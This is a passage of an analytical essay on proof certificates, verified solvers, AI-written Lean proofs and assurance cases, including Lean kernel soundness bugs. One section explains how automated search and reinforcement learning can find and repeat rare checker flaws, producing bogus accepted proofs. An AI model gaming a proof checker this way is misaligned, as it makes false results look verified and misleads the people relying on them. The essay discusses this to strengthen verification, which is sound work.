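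SMT certificates are difficult because they involve so many kinds of step. If a = b and p(a) is true, then p(b) cannot be false, but Philipp's certificate for this takes eight steps. It must state the three assumptions, unpack the negation, justify the equivalence of p(a) and p(b) by congruence, and turn that equivalence into clauses that the rest of the proof can use. His Isabelle development for SMT is 14,624 lines long, compared with 1,408 for LRAT. When Z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails the check.

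Philipp checked 3,726 Z3 answers in about the time the original verification took, which is encouraging, but the test was narrow. He designed the format for the kind of query that Verus produces, and the programs were his own examples and checkers, so the perfect success rate doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. The timings also don't separate out the time Z3 takes to write certificates. Work on other SMT solvers was less advanced in 2024, when Fleury and his colleagues were connecting cvc5 to Isabelle. They could translate cvc5's rewriting rules automatically, but most of the translated rules still needed a proof, and the rule set was not yet final. Shankar's concern about the work that proofs create for developers applies much better to SMT than to SAT.

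### Verified solvers and common practice

A verified solver would avoid this overhead, because its answers need no certificate. Simple verified solvers can be reasonably fast. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020) describes a verified DPLL solver that was as fast as an equivalent program in C# and took about twice as long as one in C++. But this is an easy comparison, because plain DPLL is far behind the methods leading solvers use.

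*Verifying solvers* (Fleury, 2022) reports a comparison of three of the more advanced verified solvers by Skotåm, the developer of one of them, CreuSAT. On problems from the 2015 SAT Competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each, IsaSAT solved 305, CreuSAT 224 and versat 122. Only IsaSAT has a proof that covers all its answers, and it still performs worse than the best unverified solvers. Improving it is also slow. Restarts can be added to a solver like CreuSAT by calling the existing backtracking function. In IsaSAT, Fleury had to change the abstract algorithm, carry the change through each more detailed version, and prove that the counter that schedules the restarts never overflows. He joked that the only uses of verified solvers so far were "finishing last at SAT Competition, getting Masters, or PhDs". IsaSAT's performance and the effort needed to improve it support Shankar's judgement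 that verifying the leading tools is impractical.

Verified checkers did become common practice, at least for SAT. In 2010, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fed random formulas to SAT solvers and found bugs in nearly all of them. The SAT Competition later made proofs mandatory, and a solver now gets credit for an "unsatisfiable" answer only if its proof passes a check. According to Fleury, one accepted route in 2024 was to have drat-trim add the hints and the verified checker cake_lpr check the result. It matters that a verified program does the final check, because Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim.

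The solver that Shankar wanted inside the checker did not catch on in the same way. He included it so that fast tools could leave gaps in their certificates, but once solvers or untrusted helpers could fill those gaps with little computation, the trusted program no longer had to search. Philipp's checker for *bit-vectors*, the fixed-length binary numbers that computers use, still has something like his design. It translates each problem into a SAT formula and calls CaDiCaL to solve it. CaDiCaL is unverified, though, so it has to supply an LRAT certificate for the verified part of the checker to confirm.

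## Machine-generated proofs and assurance evidence

Shankar discussed AI in *Beyond QED*, the workshop talk of 10 April 2026 in which he recalled his work on Gödel's theorem. In his summary for the programme, AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026), he asked whether generative AI can help people at every skill level understand, create and use beautiful mathematics. He wanted AI to pinpoint mistakes in proofs, whether people or machines wrote them, and to help people produce formal proofs that bring out simple, reusable patterns of reasoning.

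Shankar suggested uses for AI at every stage of formalization. While people explore a problem, a model can translate their informal description into a formal one. While they develop the proof, it can suggest steps, find lemmas and diagnose failures. Afterwards, it can tidy the proof, explain it in prose, and reorganize it so that other proofs can reuse its parts. He estimated that debugging wrong definitions, wrong conjectures and failed proof attempts takes 95 percent of the time, so a model that spots a false conjecture early could save a lot of work.

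Shankar had tried one of these uses by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to explain a PVS program of his. The program tries to place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. Most of the argument for its correctness is in its types. The search function may return only a solution or a failure marker, and the marker only if no solution exists. One of its inputs is another function that searches the remaining rows, and that function's type makes the same guarantee about those rows. PVS can therefore establish that the whole program is correct by checking each piece against its types. These checks left 21 proof obligations, and Shankar proved five of them interactively, in five to ten steps each.

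Claude described how the program tries each column in a row and then moves to the next row. Shankar found the explanation impressive but "quite hand-wavy", and said it missed the significance of the result type and of the function passed in. Claude had explained what the program does but not why it is correct. A single exchange about one program is weak evidence about what models can do.

Shankar asked whether AI models will "even need proof assistants for ground truth", and left the question open. He warned that delegating all proving to AI could build up technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder), erode human skill, increase inequality and overwhelm the world with "AI slop". He quoted the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote in 1999 that he expected computers in 2099 to be better than people at proving theorems.

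### An AI model as a frontline verifier

Shankar's 2008 scheme can be applied to AI by a short inference, though his slides do not make it. Since almost any tool can be the frontline verifier, an AI model that writes formal proofs can take that role, with the proof as its certificate. A sound checker's guarantee does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so a theorem whose proof passes is equally well supported however often the model is wrong. The model's reliability affects only how many attempts fail first. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) similarly describe Lean as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search".

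Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, called producing proofs a distraction when he was developing Z3. In *Lean*, a talk given on the same day as Shankar's, de Moura (2026) presented grind, an SMT-inspired proof procedure that produces an ordinary Lean proof for every fact it derives. This puts Lean at the proof-generation end of Shankar's range.

The inference holds only if the checker is sound in fact, not just by design, and the formal statement is the one people meant.

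### Two AI proofs checked in Lean

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives, so there is probably no fast algorithm for doing so. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask a model to assemble basic claims scattered across it. Early confidence in the proof therefore came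 mainly from Lean.

Lean's kernel checked that the formal proof follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, but it could not check that the formal statement correctly expresses Khot's conjecture. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run tests before they rely on AI-generated Lean code, and adds that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. That leaves open whether anyone ran a second checker on this particular proof or compared its formal statement with Khot's.

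The same release gives an early answer to Shankar's question about ground truth. About 45 percent of its 722 papers came with Lean code. According to Xena, three papers have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes OpenAI's earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers are a small sample, but a sign error is the sort of mistake that a kernel catches, so this model at least still needed a proof assistant.

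Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many minor ones. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean version proves in a different way. Shankar had hoped that AI would expose mistakes in human proofs like this.

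Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The paper's front page mentions no second checker. The statement of the theorem is hard to audit because, to state that every finite simple group is on the list, the code has to define everything on the list, including sixteen families of groups "of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups. If one definition covered groups that it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker, but the kernel would still accept it. Axiom consulted several group theorists about the list of errors in the literature. Comparing the Lean definitions with the intended ones is a separate task that needs the same kind of expert.

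Shorter theorems are easier to audit. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a proof of a 2026 result about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Users of the proof have to audit only one file, which defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem. A program called Comparator confirms that the rest of the code proves this statement using only three permitted axioms. Comparator takes the statement from the user's file, and Philipp learned the value of this precaution from Sundance. It also builds the untrusted code in a sandbox that limits what the code can do to the computer.

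The separate file matters because a Lean user can be misled even when the kernel has no fault. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) pointed out that code can change the meaning of a familiar symbol, so that a proof of a true statement about something else looks like a proof of a false statement about arithmetic. Lean's official tools did not catch this at the time. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications as well as proofs, but insists that reading the formal statement and confirming that it matches what one meant "remains the human job".

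### Faults in the checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was bogus. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because that part was ported from the official code. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. In their Lean (2026) release notes they urged anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

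By September, Lean's developers had fixed three more routes to a contradiction that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. According to the Lean release notes, nanoda also accepted a bogus proof that used one of these routes. Another route relied on a fault in Lean's runtime, not the kernel's own code. All three needed deliberately constructed input. The same month, the security firm Trail of Bits described a fault outside the kernel that it had come across while using GPT-5.6. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few meaningless lines as a checked proof.

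A second checker reduces the risk, but less than one might expect. According to Reservoir, Comparator's results normally depend on Lean's kernel being correct, while with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two checkers must be correct. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off. In July, even this weaker condition failed for anyone whose copy of nanoda was a week out of date, because the Collatz proof used a different bug in each program.

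A verified checker of the kind Shankar proposed would probably have avoided the Collatz fault, which Lean's developers describe as an implementation bug and not a flaw in Lean's theory. An attempt to prove that the kernel follows the theory should have failed at the missing check. That proof would not have covered the runtime fault. Davis and Myreen also verified the runtime under Milawa to guard against faults of that kind.

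These faults matter more for AI than for human authors. A mathematician who writes a proof is trying to make it valid and submits few versions, so a rare flaw in the checker will probably never affect the result. An automated search makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. Suppose one in a million attempts to prove a false statement triggers a flaw. Ten attempts carry a risk of about one in 100,000, but ten million independent attempts will almost certainly produce an accepted "proof". Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, makes this worse because the model learns to repeat whatever the checker accepted. De Moura quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

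So the claim that a model's reliability doesn't matter holds only if the checker is sound. If the checker has even a rare flaw, it matters how hard the model searches and what its training rewarded. This is still little reason to doubt the two large proofs above, because the known kernel faults require peculiar constructions that a proof not designed to exploit them is unlikely to contain, and anyone can run a stored proof through a repaired checker. Persistent searching by AI has also helped people find these faults, which is improving Lean's checkers.

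### Combining evidence from many tools

The claim that an aircraft or a medical pump is safe rests on many kinds of evidence, whereas a theorem needs only one proof. Developers present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about the system, such as its safety, is true. In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar presents a system for building and maintaining these arguments. The Evidential Tool Bus connects solvers, model checkers, theorem provers and testing tools on different machines. Users write rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, to specify which results together support which claims.

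One of Shankar's examples lists every assignment that makes a formula true. The rules call SRI's solver Yices, record the assignment it finds, add a condition that excludes this assignment, and repeat until Yices returns "unsatisfiable". For the formula *p or q*, Yices returns three assignments and then "unsatisfiable". The Tool Bus treats a derivation tree as the proof that the list is complete. The tree has this claim at its root and the four results from Yices among its leaves.

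Anyone can check that the tree follows the rules, but the proof also depends on its leaves being correct. The three assignments are easy to confirm by substituting them into the formula. The final answer establishes that the list is complete, and a user would need a certificate and a checker like those for SAT to confirm it independently. The Tool Bus also uses Git, a version-control system, to identify the exact files that each claim is about, and Cyberlogic, a logic of signed attestations, to authenticate claims. A signature lets a reviewer confirm who vouches for a result and that nobody has altered it since, but the result may still be wrong.

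### Efficient arguments and the Nimrod fire

An assurance case usually contains steps that no program can check, so people have to be able to find its mistakes. Shankar therefore asks for efficient arguments, in which any flaws are easy to identify. His example is the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. The official inquiry, the Haddon-Cave report, found that a duct that could ignite fuel ran dangerously close to a fuel tank.

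For an aircraft with a duct beside its fuel tank, Shankar's efficient argument would support a single claim, that fuel and sources of ignition never interact outside the combustion chamber. To defend that claim, an engineer has to check every place where the two come close, and the duct is an obvious counterexample. An engineer who covered the duct and the tank separately, each with its own test results, could write a much longer argument and never consider them together.

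By this standard the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a very inefficient argument, since an expert struggled even to find its main claims. Mathematicians can tolerate that when a kernel checks every step, but engineers can't, because a kernel cannot detect a hazard that is missing from the model.

### What a checker can confirm in an assurance case

Shankar gives a simple example of software that has to keep a room's temperature within a range. The argument that it will do so assumes a leakage rate for the room and a certain heater performance and sensor accuracy. Suppose that the room must not fall below 18 °C, the sensor may read up to half a degree too high, the heater takes up to two minutes to respond, and the room loses at most 0.1 degrees a minute in the meantime. If the software turns the heater on when the reading falls to 18.7, the true temperature is at least 18.2 at that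 moment and at least 18.0 when the heater takes effect. A checker can confirm this reasoning and the code that implements it. But if someone opens a window and the room loses a degree a minute, the temperature could fall to 16.2 even though the proofs are still valid.

| Part of the argument | What can confirm it |
|---|---|
| The assumptions and the design together keep the room in range | Proof checker |
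| Each component's code does what the design requires | Proof checker |
| The code always finishes in time | Timing analysis, given an accurate model of the processor |
| The leakage rate, heater performance and sensor accuracy | Measurement |
| 18 °C is the right minimum | The people responsible for the room |

Shankar wants assurance cases to cover intent (what the software should do), correctness (whether it does that) and innocuity (whether anything else it does could cause harm). Proof checkers help most with correctness, but a program with proofs can still have bugs that the proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. A tool that feeds programs malformed input found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a way to make lean-zip's archive reader fail. Neither contradicted a theorem, because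 the proofs assumed the runtime was correct and nobody had written a specification for that part of the reader.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the Python testing library Hypothesis, thinks people expect too much of formal verification for AI safety. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treated the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would be easier but irrelevant to the real model. He also criticizes proposals to prove an AI system safe relative to a formal model of the world, because someone then has to show that this model matches reality. He would rather people studied the possible threats directly. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would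 take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

The best reply starts from his point that verification moves the problem. This is worthwhile if what remains is smaller and easier to examine. Comparator moves the problem from a long AI-written proof to a short statement that a mathematician can read, and the temperature argument moves it to a few quantities that an engineer can measure. Neither requires verifying a neural network. Engineers can likewise verify a sandbox, access control or proof checker that limits what an AI system can do, without trusting the model itself.

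This reply works only where people can state the remaining assumptions and test them. It fails for DNA, because nobody can yet write down what makes a sequence safe, and for any general claim that an AI system will do no harm. Hatfield-Dodds is right about those cases, and he doesn't object to verification in narrower ones, since he wants it to be one method among several.

He also favours writing verified software with AI's help, but doubts that it could replace general AI systems, partly because he thinks explicit programs will not match machine learning at what it does best. Philipp's AI-written checkers suggest that such software is becoming easier to produce. But easier proofs don't help with tasks that nobody knows how to specify, and these include many of the tasks people give to AI models.
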